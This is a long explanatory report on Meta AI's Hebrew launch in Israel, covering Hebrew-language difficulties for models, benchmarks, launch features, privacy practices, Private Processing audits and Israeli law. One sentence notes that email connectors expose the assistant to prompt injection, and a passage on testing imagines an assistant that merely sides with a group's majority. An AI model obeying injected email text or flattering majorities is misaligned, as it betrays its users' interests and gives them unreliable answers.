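Hebrew has no neutral way to tell one person "you need to rest". The sentence is אתה צריך לנוח when addressed to a man and את צריכה לנוח when addressed to a woman. A model trained mostly on English has seen many sentences in which "you" doesn't indicate gender, and it may use the masculine, the usual default in Hebrew instructions and advertising.

Users sometimes reveal their gender in what they write. A woman who writes אני צריכה עזרה ("I need help") does so with the final ה of the verb. Depending on the tokenizer, that letter may be its own token or make the whole word a different token, but either way the model receives the information. It has to keep using that information for the rest of the conversation, or it starts addressing her as a man halfway through. Meta may add the user's gender to a request, which could help with the grammar, but it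 does not appear to have said whether it uses the information that way.

Text direction mostly affects the app rather than the model. Hebrew runs from right to left and English from left to right, but computers store both in reading order, so the model does not receive Hebrew backwards. The phone arranges the words for display. Many programs choose a paragraph's direction from its first letter, so a Hebrew answer that opens with "WhatsApp" may get an English layout, with its parts in the wrong order and the full stop at the wrong end, even if the model wrote it correctly. Mixed text also uses some extra tokens, because Hebrew attaches its prefixes to foreign names, as in ב-WhatsApp ("on WhatsApp"), and the tokenizer has to switch alphabets mid-word.

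All these problems get worse when a model has little Hebrew to learn from. Hebrew has roughly ten million speakers and makes up well under 1% of the text on the web. With so little data, a tokenizer forms few Hebrew units, and rare word forms appear only a handful of times in training. The model also learns less about Israeli places, offices and habits, and may write Hebrew that reads like translated English. The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, called the gap between English and both Hebrew and Arabic "significant" in an undated announcement, *Next step in Artificial Intelligence applications in Hebrew and Arabic*. The agency put about NIS 30 million into 17 projects to narrow the gap, including one to detect invented answers in Hebrew models.

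*SemiticGPT 3B* describes an experiment meant to show how much a model needs training in a language to work well in it. Before the final stage of training, the model correctly judged whether a Hebrew text was positive or negative 53.0% of the time. Its accuracy was 51.5% after a final stage in English only and 84.5% after one in several languages. But the English-only training barely improved the model's accuracy in English either, from 51.5% to 52.0%. That training may have been poor, in which case the experiment is weak evidence about whether skills carry over from English to Hebrew.

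It is unknown how much Hebrew text Muse Spark was trained on. A smaller model, Muse Glimmer, provides a small hint. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* describes it as "distilled from Muse Spark", meaning that its developers trained it to imitate the larger model. The model's description, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, mentions training data from more than 100 languages. Meta evidently has text in many languages, but it may have very little in some of them.

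### How well models do in Hebrew tests

Recent tests suggest that the best models have overcome much of this. *HeRE* (2026), published in October, tests whether a model can identify how two things in a Hebrew sentence are related, such as a person and the town where they were born. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Google's downloadable Gemma 4 scored almost the same. The best setup beat the next five by at most 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within the margin of error.

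The researchers also compared instructions in Hebrew with instructions in English. The best scores in the two languages differed by at most 0.002 for Gemini and Gemma, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.013 higher with Hebrew instructions. English instructions should have helped if these models still had trouble with Hebrew itself. But the models were weaker on some types of relation than on others. When the researchers gave every type equal weight, instead of letting the common ones dominate, scores fell by 0.115 on average.

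*Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (November 2026) is less favorable, though it covers smaller models. The task is to decide whether one Hebrew text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers generated the correct labels automatically from older Hebrew datasets, then compared them with the judgments of two annotators and two inexpensive models on 315 pairs.

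| Judge | Agreement with the label, all pairs | Contradictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 82.9% | 63.2% |
| Annotator 2 | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 79.9% | 56.0% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 73.7% | 45.7% |

With so few pairs, each overall score has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, so Gemini was about as good as the first annotator. GPT was clearly behind both annotators. Some of the automatic labels may be wrong, because the annotators often disagreed with them, especially about contradictions. Gemini agreed with 95.2% of the labels on pairs from a question-answering dataset but only 65.1% on pairs from one of the summary datasets.

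Neither test requires a model to write good Hebrew, so a model could identify every relation correctly and still address women as men. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which presents a family of Hebrew models, tests skills closer to what people want from an assistant. Its five chat tasks include summarising documents and translating into Hebrew, and for both the researchers counted how often a model's text beat one from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another task requires common sense to resolve ambiguous pronouns. The largest Dicta model, with 24 billion parameters, did very well on the tasks that depend most on a feel for the language. In *HeRE*, though, it trailed Gemma 4, a larger general model, by 0.08.

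Older kinds of Hebrew tests are even less useful for judging chatbots. *NeoDictaBERT* (2025) covers small models that label text or find answers in it but do not hold conversations. Among the earlier models it lists, the Hebrew model AlephBertGimmel beat the multilingual mBERT at recognising sentiment, 89.5% to 84.2%, but lost to it at answering questions, 68.0 to 74.3.

No public Hebrew evaluation appears to include Muse Spark. *Dicta-LM 3.0* and *NeoDictaBERT* came out before Meta announced it, and the main comparisons in the two later studies involve models from Google and OpenAI. Muse Spark's Hebrew may be decent, since models with similar general scores do well in the language, but those models come from companies that had offered their assistants in Hebrew for years, and Meta had not.

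Meta's own tests do not show how good the assistant's Hebrew is. *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, which lists the tests behind the April scores, names only two languages, English and Chinese, both in a set of 2,024 questions about images. The July list contains no Hebrew or multilingual test. Meta also ran safety checks in what it called "the most commonly used languages on Meta services". Those checks count how often answers break Meta's content rules, so a clumsy or mistaken Hebrew answer would pass as long as it was harmless.

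According to the July report, Meta has fresh copies of the model comment on roughly a thousand real conversations every night. The comments on non-English conversations raised questions about "multilingual and cultural fidelity". This is weak evidence, since a model's assessments of its own work are unreliable and the comments came from a version earlier than 1.1. Still, it is the closest Meta has come in these reports to acknowledging a problem with languages other than English.

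Outsiders have been able to test the model's Hebrew since July, when Meta opened a public preview of Muse Spark 1.1 to developers. A researcher could give it the same 315 Hebrew pairs and compare its score with Gemini's. The result would apply only to the model, not to the assistant in WhatsApp, where Meta adds its own instructions, safety filters and information about the user. Any of these could make the Hebrew better or worse.

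## What Meta launched in Israel on 30 June 2026

On the morning of 30 June, Meta announced that Meta AI was available in Hebrew to people in Israel. It does not appear to have published the Israeli announcement online, so the best record of the launch is that day's news coverage. Trabelsi's report in Globes came first, followed by Kahan's on Ynet at 10:54 and Walla's at 11:29. The three reports largely agree, but they were probably all based on the same statement. They are therefore much better evidence of what Meta promised than of what worked.

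The Yeshiva World published an English report that evening. It lists nearly the same features as Kahan's article, in much the same order, so it is probably a summary of that article rather than separate confirmation.

### Where Israelis could use it

Trabelsi and Kahan both say Meta AI is available in the Meta AI app, on the website meta.ai and in WhatsApp. Kahan considered WhatsApp the most significant. Kahan's Hebrew refers to the desktop and mobile versions of the website, not to a separate program for computers, as The Yeshiva World's phrase "desktop and mobile platforms" might suggest.

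Four days later, Channel 13 reported a new Meta AI button in WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram.

| Place | Trabelsi and Kahan, 30 June | Channel 13, 4 July | Meta's general app description, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI app | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| meta.ai | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| WhatsApp | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instagram and Facebook | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Messenger | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

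The last column comes from the app's page in Apple's App Store, where Meta describes the product in general and warns that some features work only in certain countries and languages. Channel 13 may have described this general product rather than the Israeli launch. Its summary also says that Meta "will" build the tool into the three apps, which could mean at a later date.

Meta's earlier launch in Arabic is another reason for doubt. In February 2025, Meta specifically said that people could use the assistant in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. If Meta had added the assistant to all four in Israel, two reporters would probably not both have left out three of them. It seems safest to count only the app, the website and WhatsApp as part of the launch, and to treat Instagram and Facebook as possible but unconfirmed. Meta could also have added the assistant to those two between 30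 June and 4 July.

Kahan's headline also mentions Meta's glasses, although Israel was not on Meta's list of supported countries. The glasses may also do less in Hebrew than in English. A Meta help page says Hebrew is available "through our partners" and that calls, messages and the choice of voices may be missing. Answers to questions such as "What am I looking at?" may also take longer.

### The announced features

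| Feature | Reported by |
|---|---|
| Conversation in Hebrew | Trabelsi, Kahan, Walla |
| Making images | Kahan, Walla, Channel 13 |
| Editing images | Kahan, Walla |
| Making videos | Kahan, Channel 13 |
| Editing videos | Kahan |
| Analysing photographs | Kahan, Walla, Channel 13 |
| Connecting Gmail or Outlook | Kahan |
| Answering in group chats | Channel 13 |

It is unclear whether all of this worked in all three places. Kahan wrote that Israelis could hold conversations, make images and videos, and send photographs for analysis "without leaving the chat app". That phrase may apply to the whole list or only to the photographs, so videos may have been limited to the app and the website.

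Muse Spark replies only in text, so a different model must have made the pictures. On 7 July, a week after the launch, Meta announced its new image model, Muse Image. According to Reuters' *Meta expands generative AI tools with Muse Image rollout* (2026), the model would let people make images in direct chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp, with limited availability at first. Meta had already offered image generation on WhatsApp to users in the Middle East by February 2025, so an older model probably made the first Israeli pictures.

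The link to Gmail or Outlook is a connector, which lets the assistant read an outside account. With most such tools, the user signs in to Google or Microsoft and approves access, and the email service then issues a digital key that works until it expires or the user cancels it. If the user asks when their flight to Athens leaves, the assistant can search the inbox for the booking email, add its text to the conversation and find the departure time there. Kahan wrote one sentence about this feature, and it is unclear whether it worked inside WhatsApp.

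Connecting an inbox also exposes the assistant to prompt injection. If connectors worked in Israel from the first day, they arrived at least nine days before Muse Spark 1.1, which is more resistant to these attacks.

### From a photograph of a fridge to dinner

Kahan's example of a photograph of the fridge could go like this in WhatsApp:

1. The user opens a chat with Meta AI, attaches the photograph and types מה אפשר להכין מזה לארוחת ערב? ("What can I make from this for dinner?").
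2. The model identifies the food it can see, perhaps chicken, peppers, half an onion and a block of cheese. It cannot see into the vegetable drawer or a pot with a lid on, and it may misjudge how much is left in a carton.
3. It looks for dishes that use most of these ingredients. It may assume that the user also has oil, salt and rice, which the photograph does not show.
4. It recommends a dish and explains how to make it. Chicken baked with cheese would be a reasonable suggestion from the photograph alone, but useless to someone who keeps kosher and does not mix meat with milk.
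5. The user replies that they keep kosher, or that they have no oven. The earlier messages are still part of the conversation, so the model can suggest something else without a new photograph.

At the fourth step, an assistant that has information about its users could do better than one that relies only on the photograph. Meta says it personalises answers, but it is unknown whether Meta AI would take a user's dietary rules into account without being told.

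Meta was already using this example in April 2024, when it promoted the assistant as a way to plan dinner "based on what's in your fridge". Llama 3, the model the assistant used then, could read only text, so people in a chat would have had to type the ingredients themselves. The photograph saves them the typing, but the rest of the task is much the same.

Kahan also suggested sending a screenshot of a conversation. On Channel 13, the technology expert Hadar Aviel proposed photographing a meal and asking how many calories it contains. This is harder than the fridge example because the answer depends on things a picture hardly shows, such as two tablespoons of olive oil, which add about 240 calories to a salad.

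### Answers from Instagram, Facebook and Threads

Kahan pointed out that Meta AI relies on trends, posts and recommendations from Instagram, Facebook and Threads (Meta's text-based social network) for its answers, whereas its competitors rely largely on links from the web. Kahan concluded that people who trust what they read on those networks will be happy with the results.

Meta partly confirms this on the App Store page, where it says the assistant "taps into what people are sharing and talking about" on the three networks. For restaurants and outings, the assistant draws on reviews, posts and what is popular, and shows ratings and photographs. For shopping, it takes into account the creators the user follows and the brands they like. In an update to its Muse Spark announcement in May, Meta added that the assistant could bring up recommendations from maps and from Reels, Meta's short videos,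 during a spoken conversation.

None of this confirms Kahan's suggestion that posts outweigh web pages. Some of the questions go to partner companies, which may well include search engines.

The choice of source matters because a language model learns nothing new after its training ends. To answer a question about this week, an assistant typically runs a search, adds the text it finds to the user's question and has the model write an answer from both. If the search returns mostly posts, the model can leave out results that look unreliable but cannot replace them with pages the search did not find.

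Nobody appears to have tested how this affects answers about Israel, so the following is inference:

- **Places.** Posts could help with a café that opened last month and has no website. They are probably less reliable for facts that change, such as opening hours on Friday or whether a restaurant still has its kosher certificate. A restaurant with photogenic desserts may also do better than one whose regulars never post.
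- **Products.** People who own a stroller can describe problems that the manufacturer will not mention. But companies pay some creators for praise, and a foreign creator's recommendation may be for a model that Israeli shops do not sell. Two people who follow different creators could also get different advice.
- **News.** Posts are fast, which is useful during a rocket alert or a train strike. They also repeat one another. If 20 people share the same false rumour, a search can return 20 results that seem to confirm it, and all of them come from one mistake.

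Language could make these problems worse. There are far fewer posts in Hebrew than in English, so the answer to a question about a small town may depend on posts from a handful of people. It is also unclear whether a question in Hebrew would bring up posts in Arabic, which could matter a great deal in Nazareth. Meta may not have turned on this feature for Hebrew at launch. If so, the answers would depend more on web pages and the model's training.

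Someone could run a basic test with little effort by asking Meta AI, ChatGPT and Gemini for the opening hours of 50 Israeli restaurants, then phoning the restaurants to check the answers.

### Whether everyone got it at once

It is unknown whether all Israelis got access on 30 June. Kahan wrote that the assistant was available "now" and did not mention a gradual rollout, but Meta had introduced the Arabic version gradually. An Israeli who did not find the button that morning may have had an old version of WhatsApp, or Meta may not have enabled it for their account yet.

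People who used WhatsApp in a browser probably had to wait longer for the assistant. On 25 July, Moshe Lampert (2026) reported on the news site Arutz Sheva, in *וואטסאפ משתנה* ("WhatsApp is changing"), that Meta was gradually rolling it out to WhatsApp Web users. Until then, Israelis could use meta.ai on a computer.

Some people may have thought Meta AI couldn't make images or videos because of the account they used to log in. According to Meta's help page, people can log in to meta.ai with a Facebook or Instagram account, but may then be unable to make images or videos. Meta doesn't recommend a particular account on the page, and many people would choose the Facebook login they already have.

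The same page describes spoken conversations, questions about live video from the phone's camera, and a Shopping mode. The launch coverage appears to contain nothing on whether Israelis got any of these features. Meta does not seem to have published a list of features for Israel.

### "No limit, no payment"

Channel 13 promised in its headline an assistant with "no limit, no payment", a phrase that came from Aviel, not Meta. Aviel said in the interview people could make as many pictures as they wanted.

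The claim about payment is probably right. Meta has long promoted the assistant as free, and there is no sign that it charged Israelis for basic use. Being free was less of an advantage than Channel 13 suggested, though, because ChatGPT and Gemini also had free versions.

The claim that there was no limit is doubtful. Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) for the week of the Israeli launch announced that Meta One was gradually rolling out. This subscription offers extra features in Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp and "more access to AI capabilities", so people without it must get less. It is unclear whether Israelis could subscribe at the time, or how many pictures a free user could make before reaching a limit. Someone who made two or three a day might never have reached it.

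## What Meta learns from an Israeli user's chats with the assistant

On launch day, Kahan warned that Meta's habit of pushing into every part of people's lives to sell advertising might keep privacy-minded Israelis away from the assistant. Advertising does bring in about 98% of Meta's revenue, according to Fortune's *Meta to use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (2025), but nobody appears to have measured whether this concern kept Israelis away.

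How much Meta learns depends mostly on whom the user is writing to. Meta can read an ordinary message to Meta AI but not a WhatsApp message to a friend, even though the two chats appear next to each other on screen.

### The terms that apply in Israel

ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, has a copy of the Meta privacy policy that took effect on 16 December 2025. The policy covers "AI at Meta", the company's name for the AI features in all its apps, so it presumably covers Meta AI in WhatsApp too.

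Meta also has separate terms for its AI products. It has split them into versions for the United Kingdom, Brazil, the European Economic Area and the rest of the world, according to The Ledger's *Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes*, a newsletter about terms of service. The rest-of-the-world version presumably covers Israel.

### Four ways to mention a blood test

Suppose Dana, who lives in Ramat Gan, has just learned that her cholesterol is high. She could mention it in a private chat or tell the assistant about it. Her sister could mention it in a family group, or the assistant could find it in Dana's email.

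| Message | Can Meta read it? | How long does Meta keep it? | Training | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private WhatsApp message | No | It has no readable copy | No | No |
| Ordinary message to Meta AI | Yes | No period on its help page | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |
| Group message that mentions @Meta AI | Yes | No period on its help page | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |
| Email read through a connector | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

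**She tells her sister on WhatsApp.** Dana's phone encrypts the message before sending it, and only her sister's devices can decrypt it. WhatsApp says neither it nor Meta can read such messages or use them for advertising. WhatsApp does estimate users' general location from their phone number and internet address, and it knows which numbers belong to which group. It says it keeps no logs of who everyone is messaging, but it can see who is writing to whom when it investigates abuse, and it sometimes receives legal orders for that information.

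This protection covers chats between people. WhatsApp does not count a chat with a business as end-to-end encrypted if the business stores its messages with Meta, so Dana's chat with her clinic may not be as private.

When an Israeli user asks Meta AI what to eat, Meta receives the message. Meta says on its help page that it uses conversations with its AI to improve its AI. Its privacy policy, according to an excerpt on ConductAtlas, also lets it use them to develop AI "for Meta Products and for third parties".

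Employees or contractors may also see what Dana wrote. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) said that the company used both automated tools and people to review conversations so that the model would be less likely to repeat one person's private information to somebody else.

Meta's AI terms also let it "retain and use" personal information to personalise answers, according to *Facebook is asking to use Meta AI on photos*. The help page explains how to delete saved details but gives no date by which Meta would delete them itself.

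If Dana's sister types "@Meta AI, what can we cook for Dana, who has high cholesterol?" in the family's WhatsApp group, Meta receives that message but not the rest of the conversation or the members' contact details, according to Factly, a fact-checking site that relied on WhatsApp's help page.

This means that one mention does not open the whole group to Meta, as many people fear. But Dana's health information has still reached Meta without her typing anything. Meta's privacy policy expressly includes information that other people give its AI about someone. Dana's information also reaches Meta if her sister copies a private message from her into a chat with the assistant. Meta says in a form for objecting to AI training, a copy of which is online, that it does not train on private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI.

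If Dana has connected her Gmail account and asks Meta AI for her last result, the assistant finds the laboratory's email and Meta's computers process it, including whatever the laboratory wrote about her.

It is unclear whether Meta may use that text for training or advertising. The policy's definition of AI interactions is broad enough to include it. But Google generally forbids outside apps that read Gmail from using the mail for advertising or for training general AI models. If Meta's connector works under those rules, an email that the assistant fetches is better protected than the same email would be if the user pasted it into the chat.

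### Advertising since December 2025

On 16 December 2025, six and a half months before the Israeli launch, Meta began using people's AI chats to choose which posts, videos and ads they see. Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats with the assistant about hiking and later sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots.

Meta confirmed to Hersey and Figueiredo (2025), in *Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads*, that users cannot opt out. The policy at first exempted the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, but not Israel, so Israelis presumably came under it from the day they got the assistant. In its own announcement, Meta named no exempt countries and gave no reason for exempting any. It said only that the change would reach "most regions" and that it hoped to extend it everywhere.

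Meta responds to criticism by saying that people still have control, because they can use their ad and feed settings to adjust what they see. These settings give them less control than an opt-out would. Dana could ask for fewer ads on some subject, but she could not stop Meta from using her conversations to choose ads.

Meta also says it does not show people ads based on their conversations about religious or political views, sexual orientation, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. Dana's conversation about her cholesterol should therefore not lead to ads for pills. But Meta made this promise only for ads, not for AI training or for choosing which posts and videos people see.

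The boundaries between topics are also hard to draw in Israel. A user who asks for a recipe that doesn't combine milk and meat, or about hotels with a Sabbath lift, reveals something about their religious observance. Meta has not explained whether its software would treat these as conversations about religion or about food and travel.

Meta combines information from the accounts that a user has put in the same Accounts Center, an optional setting that links Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. If Dana has not added WhatsApp to it, Meta will not use her WhatsApp chats with the assistant to personalise her Facebook or Instagram. For many Israelis, this will be the most important exception. WhatsApp shows its own ads in Status and Channels, but it does not list AI chats among the information it uses to choose them.

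She doesn't have this protection if she asks the same question on meta.ai after logging in with Facebook. So for advertising, it is more private to use Meta AI through an unlinked WhatsApp account. Many people would probably guess the opposite, since WhatsApp holds their personal messages.

### How Private Processing works

Private Processing, the system behind Writing Help, is meant to keep messages hidden from Meta while a model processes them. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the processor seals off from the rest of the machine, including the software that runs it, and from the staff who operate it. Meta originally built it to summarise unread messages and suggest wording.

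Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated on 20 October 2026, describes what happens to a request:

1. The phone obtains a digital token, which proves that it is running the real WhatsApp but not whose phone it is.
2. It downloads an encryption key from an outside company, currently Fastly. If Meta handed out the keys itself, it could give one person a unique key and recognise their requests by it.
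3. The phone sends the request through a relay that an outside company runs. The relay knows the phone's internet address but cannot read the request. Meta receives the request without the address.
4. The server proves which software it is running. Its processor calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it, and the phone compares the fingerprint with a log kept by another company, Cloudflare. If they do not match, the phone sends no messages. Engineers call this step attestation.
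5. The phone encrypts the messages with a key that only it and the sealed environment have.
6. The model reads the messages inside the sealed environment and writes a reply. The environment stores nothing afterwards, so in a longer conversation the phone has to send the earlier messages again with every new one.
7. The reply travels back to the phone, again with encryption that Meta cannot remove.

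This is weaker than the encryption between Dana and her sister, whose messages only the two of them can decrypt. A computer in Meta's data centre decrypts Dana's messages to the assistant, and she has to trust that the computer stays sealed. Meta acknowledges in the paper that the technology is different and "requires different security guarantees".

Some of the known weaknesses are in the hardware. AMD, which makes the main processors, does not promise protection against some attacks that infer secrets from how a processor uses its memory. When a model needs several NVIDIA chips, data travels between them unencrypted. Meta replies that the connection is very fast and that nobody sells equipment for tapping it. Meta also admitted in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that researchers had repeatedly broken into sealed environments of this kind. It responded by adding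 more layers of defence, above all the relay, which should stop an attacker from steering a chosen person's messages to a machine the attacker has tampered with.

Outsiders cannot check everything either. Meta promises to let researchers inspect the programs but keeps the models and their standing instructions private.

Web searches are the biggest exception for ordinary users. When the model needs current information, it sends a search query out of the sealed environment as plain text, first to Meta's ordinary computers and then to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each request to five queries. It says it does not connect the queries with the user's identity, but 100 characters are enough to include a name and a diagnosis. The user can see the queries and turn web search off.

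### Incognito Chat

An ordinary chat with Meta AI does not have this protection. On 13 May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode that does have it, according to *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* (Chan, 2026). The mode runs the assistant through Private Processing in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app.

Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) promised that nobody, "not even Meta", could read these conversations, that Meta would not save them, and that the messages would disappear by default. It said that the makers of other apps with incognito modes can still see the questions and answers. If the mode works as Meta describes, Meta has nothing from the conversation to use for training or advertising, apart from any search queries.

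The user starts a session from an icon in the Meta AI chat. According to Quartz (2026), the session ends when the user leaves the app or locks the phone, and the assistant remembers nothing from it. The mode is therefore awkward for tasks that take several days, such as planning a trip, but it suits a question like Dana's.

It is unknown whether Incognito Chat works in Israel or in Hebrew. Meta said in May that it would introduce the mode "over the coming months" and listed no countries or languages. Kahan raised privacy in the launch report but did not mention Incognito Chat. Meta had released Writing Help elsewhere without giving a date for Israel, so Israelis may not have received Incognito Chat along with the assistant. Users in Israel can check by opening a chat with Meta AI and looking for the icon, though finding it would not show how well the mode handles Hebrew.

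### What outside reviewers found

Meta hired two security companies to examine Private Processing before releasing the first features. NCC Group listed 21 problems and Trail of Bits listed 28, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks on its review and rated eight of its 28 findings as high in severity, according to Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). Several of the serious ones concerned attestation, the step on which everything else depends. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains two that show how the system could have failed without users noticing:

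- The server loaded some settings after the processor had taken its fingerprint. A dishonest Meta employee could have used those settings to load a program that copied every message. The fingerprint would still have matched, and phones would have gone on sending messages. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain and checks for the dangerous ones.
- The server's proof contained nothing new for each connection. An attacker who broke into one sealed environment once could have saved its proof and keys, then used them on a fake server for as long as they liked. Meta now includes a random number from the phone in every proof, so an old one no longer works.

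Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four before the launch. It left the other eight, all minor, unfixed and gave the reviewers its reasons for each. Trail of Bits concluded that sealed environments can make private AI features possible, but only if engineers get a very large number of details right.

NCC Group's team spent 115 person-days on its review in the first half of 2025, according to its *Public Report* (2025). CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* described the result as a strong privacy design with critical dependencies and some remaining openings for attack. NCC Group's report cautions that the team worked mainly from source code, within a fixed time, and that no such review could be exhaustive.

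These reviews are fairly good evidence that Private Processing is a serious attempt at privacy. Meta paid for them, but it also let the companies publish embarrassing findings. The reviews are much weaker evidence about Incognito Chat, because both companies finished in 2025, months before Meta announced the mode. NCC Group reviewed a service that summarises a batch of messages, which is simpler than a conversation that can trigger web searches. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) listed questions about the mode that still needed independent verification.

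### Israeli privacy law

Israel's Privacy Protection Law dates from 1981. Its largest revision, Amendment 13, made the rules stricter and took effect on 14 August 2025, less than a year before Meta AI launched in Israel.

The law relies mainly on informed consent. A company that asks people for personal data must tell them whether they have to provide it, what happens if they refuse, what the data is for and who else will receive it. People may see the data a company holds about them and ask it to correct mistakes. Amendment 13 widened the definition of personal data and created a category of especially sensitive data, which includes health, political opinions and religious beliefs. Companies that handle such data on a large scale generally have to appoint a privacy officer. The regulator, the Privacy Protection Authority, can now impose much larger fines, reaching millions of shekels in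 serious cases.

Two of Meta's practices look open to challenge under these rules. One is the use of chats for advertising. Dana chose to write to the assistant, but a court might ask whether she understood that her questions could also affect her Instagram feed. Meta could answer that its policy describes this and that she was free not to use the assistant.

The other is information about people who never agreed to anything, like Dana in her sister's group message. Meta usually answers that using the assistant is optional, but that answer is weaker here because only the sister had a choice. WhatsApp advises users to "only send to Meta AI what you're comfortable with it remembering", which leaves them to protect one another.

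Israeli law still protects people less than European law in some ways. It gives them no general right to object to the use of their personal data or to have accurate data deleted. It also does not specify how far it applies to companies that process Israelis' data abroad, which could complicate a case against Meta.

In April 2025 the Privacy Protection Authority published draft guidance taking the view that the law already applied to AI systems, including their training. It is unclear whether the Authority has said anything about Meta AI in particular. Kahan mentioned neither the Authority nor the law in the launch-day warning.

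### Removing the assistant, clearing its memory and objecting

*WhatsApp function enables AI deactivation in chats*, from heise online, reports that users in Germany cannot remove Meta AI from WhatsApp, and nothing suggests that Israelis can. WhatsApp responds that the assistant learns nothing from people who never write to it, and that only a user can start a conversation with it.

Users can keep Meta AI out of a particular chat by turning on a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy, which prevents the chat's members from calling on the assistant there. Dana's family could have used it to stop her sister from asking her question in their chat, but her sister could still have copied a message into her own chat with the assistant. *What WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" Really Does* corrects a rumour that Meta AI reads every group that has not turned the setting on.

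Clearing the assistant's memory is easier. In the Meta AI app, users can tap their profile picture, then Memory, and delete one or more details. They can also tell the assistant to forget something. Meta warns that the assistant may still refer to a deleted detail if the subject came up recently. Users can also delete all their past prompts. In 2023, Meta introduced a WhatsApp command, /reset-ai, that deletes what the user has shared in a chat with an AI, but it is unclear whether it still works or whether it works in Hebrew. None of these steps can remove what a model has already learned in training.

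It is not known whether Meta accepts objections to AI training from Israelis, and Israeli law does not clearly oblige it to. In the European Union, users can object to Meta's use of their public Facebook and Instagram posts for AI. On the objection form, Meta promises to stop using both the person's public information and their conversations with its AI to develop future models. One objection covers every account in the same Accounts Center, so someone who has kept WhatsApp separate for privacy would have to object again for that account. Even after an objection, Meta may process some information about the person for its AI, such as information that comes from other people.

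## The Globes test published on 18 July 2026

Eighteen days after the launch, Trabelsi gave Meta AI a mixed review in Globes. According to the article's summary, having the assistant inside WhatsApp makes things easier for users, and its arrival is a step up in the competition for consumers who are used to ChatGPT and Gemini, but there are "several obstacles on the way".

The summary does not list the obstacles, and no other outlet appears to have reported the details. It is therefore unclear what the specific faults were, whether ChatGPT or Gemini did better on the same tasks, or whether Meta replied. Inferring the faults from common chatbot errors, or from the difficulty language models have with Hebrew, would be guesswork.

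"Obstacles" may not refer only to faults in the assistant. The Hebrew word, מכשולים, is as broad as the English one, and the summary does not make clear whether they are obstacles for users, such as wrong answers, or for Meta, such as the habit of opening ChatGPT. Still, Globes filed the article under "technology test", and "not everything is smooth" sounds more like a comment on using the product than on Meta's prospects. At least some of the obstacles were probably problems that Trabelsi ran into while trying the assistant.

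The article is 775 words long, about twice the length of Trabelsi's launch report. That is enough for a handful of tasks and their results, but not for a systematic comparison of three assistants. The main picture is a stock photograph, so it shows nothing from the test.

### Convenience and competition

The point about convenience is the easiest to accept. On Channel 13, Hadar Aviel also said that Meta's very big advantage was its presence in apps that people use all day, because they would no longer have to work with a separate chatbot and then move the result to their chat.

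But part of that advantage comes from Meta's rule against rivals. ChatGPT would also be easier to use if it were a contact in WhatsApp, as it was until January. A reviewer who finds Meta AI more convenient in Israel is right about what users experience, but that convenience is little evidence of which company designed the better assistant.

It is harder to judge whether the launch intensified competition. Trabelsi's summary includes no user numbers, and 18 days after the launch is very early to expect any. Kahan's launch-day article was more cautious. Its summary said that Meta would have to persuade people to switch in a field already full of strong rivals. The two views are compatible, because Meta can make competition harder for OpenAI and Google without winning many of their users.

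According to the same Ynet summary, Meta AI would also offer "full support" for Hebrew. A hands-on test could check that, but Globes' headline and summary do not mention the quality of the assistant's Hebrew, so they are not evidence that it was good or bad.

### Other Israeli reactions in July

Other Israeli tests from July and August may well exist, but none with described tasks and results has been found. The closest are two items from early July, though neither is really a test.

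In the Channel 13 segment, which lasts two minutes and 37 seconds, Aviel suggested photographing a dish to ask about its calories and tagging the assistant in a group chat to settle an argument. The channel's written version gives no calorie figure and no example of a settled argument, so there are no results to check. To test the first idea, someone would have to cook a dish from weighed ingredients, add up the calories and compare the total with the assistant's estimate. Testing the second would require arguments with known answers, preferably including some in which most of the group is wrong, because an assistant that always sides with the majority would otherwise do well.

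The segment mentions no faults. It agrees with Globes about convenience and has nothing to say about the obstacles.

The other is an opinion column on the Israeli site mako from 9 July. Dror Globerman (2026), in *"המוות דופק בדלת של מטא, היא בתחילת השקיעה"* ("Death is knocking at Meta's door, it is beginning to decline"), took the headline from a pessimistic New York Times column by Julia Angwin. Globerman objected to three things:

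- Meta had put its AI into all its platforms without letting users delete it.
- Meta was trying to "crawl" into Globerman's accounts at other companies.
- Meta had made it possible to use pictures from public accounts to train its new image model.

The first is a complaint about design, and it supports the view that Israelis, like Germans, cannot remove the assistant from WhatsApp. The phrase "all its platforms" also makes it a little more likely that the assistant had reached Facebook and Instagram in Israel by then, as Channel 13 had reported, though a columnist might use those words loosely.

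The second complaint, about privacy, probably refers to connectors. If so, Meta was already inviting at least some Israelis to set them up in the first ten days. Globerman doesn't name the accounts or explain what Meta did to get into them, but nothing in the column suggests that Meta got in without permission.

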